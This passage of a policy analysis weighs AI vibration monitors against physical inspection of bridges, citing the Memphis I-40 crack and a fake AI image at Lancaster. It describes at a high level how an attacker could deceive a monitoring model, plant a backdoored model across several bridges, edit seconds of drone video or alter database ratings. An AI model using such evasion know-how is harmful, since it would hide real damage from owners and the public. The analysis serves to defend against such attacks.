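Extending the inspection interval from 24 to 48 months doubles the longest time a crack can stay hidden, but the crack can end up four times as long as it would have been with the 24-month interval. For intervals above 48 months, the rules require a "service inspection" at the midpoint, a quicker check for major problems that needs no team leader and could easily miss a crack.

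An owner with a good monitor still has a serious argument for the longer interval. If the monitor misses a share m of damage and reports the rest at once, damage stays hidden for an average of m × T/2, where T is the inspection interval. Without a monitor, m is 1, so inspecting every 24 months leaves damage hidden for an average of 12 months. With a monitor that misses 5% of damage, inspecting every 48 months reduces the average to 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months. The owner does half as many routine inspections and still finds most damage sooner.

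The argument fails if someone can deceive the monitor whenever they like, because m is then 1 again. The average rises to 24 months, twice the average without a monitor. Some damage has a similar effect without an attacker, since a small crack in one girder may hardly change the vibrations. If the owner keeps the 24-month interval, the average is 0.6 months for ordinary damage and 12 months under attack. A deceived monitor is then no worse than having none, as long as the inspectors inspect as carefully as before.

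The criteria for a 48-month inspection interval concern the bridge itself, so having sensors is not enough to qualify. *Extended Inspection Interval*, the Texas transport department's policy page, requires, among other things, that the deck and the superstructure that carries it each be rated at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. Texas also excludes bridges that rely on timber to carry load. A monitor is more likely to matter in the rigorous risk assessment, where a state might offer years of reassuring reports as evidence that damage is improbable.

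FHWA estimated that longer inspection intervals would save between $131 million and $322 million over ten years, assuming that states use the 48-month interval for 30% or 65% of the eligible bridges. That estimate does not depend on monitoring, but the potential savings would give states a reason to listen to a supplier who promised to make more bridges eligible.

Inspections can also expose a model that gives false results to several owners at once. If five damaged bridges have the same backdoored model and their inspection dates are spread at random, the first inspection is due after an average of one-sixth of the inspection interval, which is four months for a 24-month interval and eight months for a 48-month one. The finding exposes the model only if somebody compares it with the model's earlier outputs. The federal procedures do not require this comparison.

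### The crack at Memphis

All of this assumes that inspectors find the damage. Inspectors missed a crack for years in the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. They discovered it on 11 May 2021, and the bridge stayed closed until 2 August. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* reports that the closure cost the trucking industry an estimated $2.4 million a day, or about $200 million in total, and that the Arkansas transport department later concluded that the crack had gone undetected since at least 2016.

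The crack was in a tie girder, part of the steelwork that holds the arch together. Such members were due for a close inspection every year. CBS News' *Inspector who missed major crack in I-40 bridge twice is fired* reports that the same employee inspected the bridge in 2019 and 2020 and recorded no crack either time. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* describes his claim that safety problems with the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing it. The team that reviewed the two inspections also missed the crack, according to Equipment World's *Inspector fired for missing crack on closed Mississippi River bridge*.

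An annual schedule would have included at least four inspections while the crack was there. If each had an independent 80% chance of finding it, all four would miss it about once in 600 cases. The failures much more likely had a common cause, such as the same person, equipment or habits. A common cause makes repeated inspections less reliable, just as a shared sensor makes two automatic checks less reliable. The Arkansas report blamed management as well as the inspector. A state that changed the team leader from one inspection to the next would make such a run of failures less likely, at little cost.

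A contractor's drone had filmed the crack in May 2019, but the contractor was inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, according to Roads & Bridges' *Arkansas DOT confirms failure in I-40 bridge inspection process*. Talk Business & Politics' *ArDOT employee fired for not catching fracture in bridge* reports that the five-hour video showed the crack for a second or two. A person watching for something else would very probably miss it, but software that examined every frame might have caught it two years before the closure.

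The case therefore supports using AI alongside inspectors. It also shows how little an attacker might have to change, since hiding the crack from such software would have required altering only a second or two of video. The crack remained on the girder, where the next inspector could find it.

### The photograph at Lancaster

An earthquake of magnitude 3.3 shook the area around Lancaster, in north-west England, on the night of 3 December 2025. A fake picture on social media then appeared to show that parts of the city's Carlisle Bridge, which carries a railway, had collapsed. The bridge was sound, but Network Rail stopped the trains after learning of the picture at about 12.30 a.m., as Luck reports in *Fake AI-generated image of damaged bridge causes rail disruption*.

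The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and affected 32 services, including freight, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Engineers went to the bridge and found it intact. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note written two weeks later by the law firm CMS, describes the picture's origin as unverified and the use of AI as suspected. The picture misled people directly, without any attack on a monitoring model, and only until someone reached the site.

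GDN Online reports that a BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which pointed out places that someone might have manipulated. Its output was useful evidence but a poor basis for restarting trains, since a chatbot can be wrong and a photograph of real damage may also look odd. In a written answer collected in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the British transport minister Lord Hendy said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report. This policy does not require anyone to recognise a fake.

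It also means that a hoaxer can stop the trains again by making another picture. Twenty such pictures a year would close that line for a total of about 30 hours. The Lancaster hoax was easy to check because anyone standing near a bridge can see whether part of it has collapsed. If an attacker made a vibration model indicate a 10% loss of stiffness in one girder, a glance would not show whether the loss was real. The owner might have to close lanes, bring in access equipment and examine the steel at arm's length, which could take days.

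### Cost, delay and the data channel

Critics can point out that physical inspection is expensive and infrequent, and that it misses damage that happens quickly. A lorry can strike a girder the day after an inspection, and a working sensor would report the impact within minutes. The standards allow for extra inspections after such events, but someone first has to know that the event happened. For damage that develops in hours, even a monitor that an attacker could fool is better than an inspection two years later.

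An inspector at the bridge does not have to trust the sensors, the network, the stored data or the model. Even if an attacker falsified all four, a crack in the steel would still be there. To defeat the inspection, the attacker would have to repair the damage, disguise it well enough to survive an examination at arm's length, or corrupt the inspector. Unlike the defences tested on classifiers, physical inspection does not become weaker when the attacker studies the model.

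This independence is easy to lose after the inspection, because inspectors enter their ratings in a database, where an intruder could change a 3 to a 6 as easily as they could alter a pressure reading. The rules offer some protection by requiring the report to identify the team leader and someone other than its author to review it. For quality assurance, an independent team also reinspects a sample of bridges, which can reveal altered ratings as well as careless ones.

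A model can also influence what inspectors notice. A team that has just read two years of "no damage" reports may spend less time under the deck. The owner could withhold the model's output until the team has recorded its own findings, then compare the two. This would take almost no extra effort, and each inspection would also be a small test of the model on that bridge.

### The four-part test

The inspection standards make one body, normally the state, responsible for inspections. The state can delegate the work to a city or a consultant but remains responsible. FHWA checks compliance every year. If a state fails to comply, FHWA can withhold federal payments for road projects under a general regulation. This penalty is heavier than most fines available against a small software supplier, but FHWA may hesitate to use it because withholding road money can also delay repairs.

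The test is only partly repeatable. Two auditors should agree on whether a qualified team leader attended, whether the inspection was on time and whether the state closed a bridge that met its closure criteria. It is harder to establish whether the inspectors looked carefully, and at Memphis the reviewers missed the crack too. The 70% mark applies to a training course, so it does not measure how likely an inspector is to find a given crack.

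Even so, the standards meet more of the definition than any of the laws on AI, because they regulate the inspection visit rather than the model. But they do not cover suppliers. A company whose monitor failed to report a crack for two years would not have breached them, and they do not help a state choose which monitor to buy. FHWA could narrow this gap through the rules on inspection intervals, by refusing any extension that relies on a monitor's reports unless independent testers have attacked that monitor and failed to hide damage from it.
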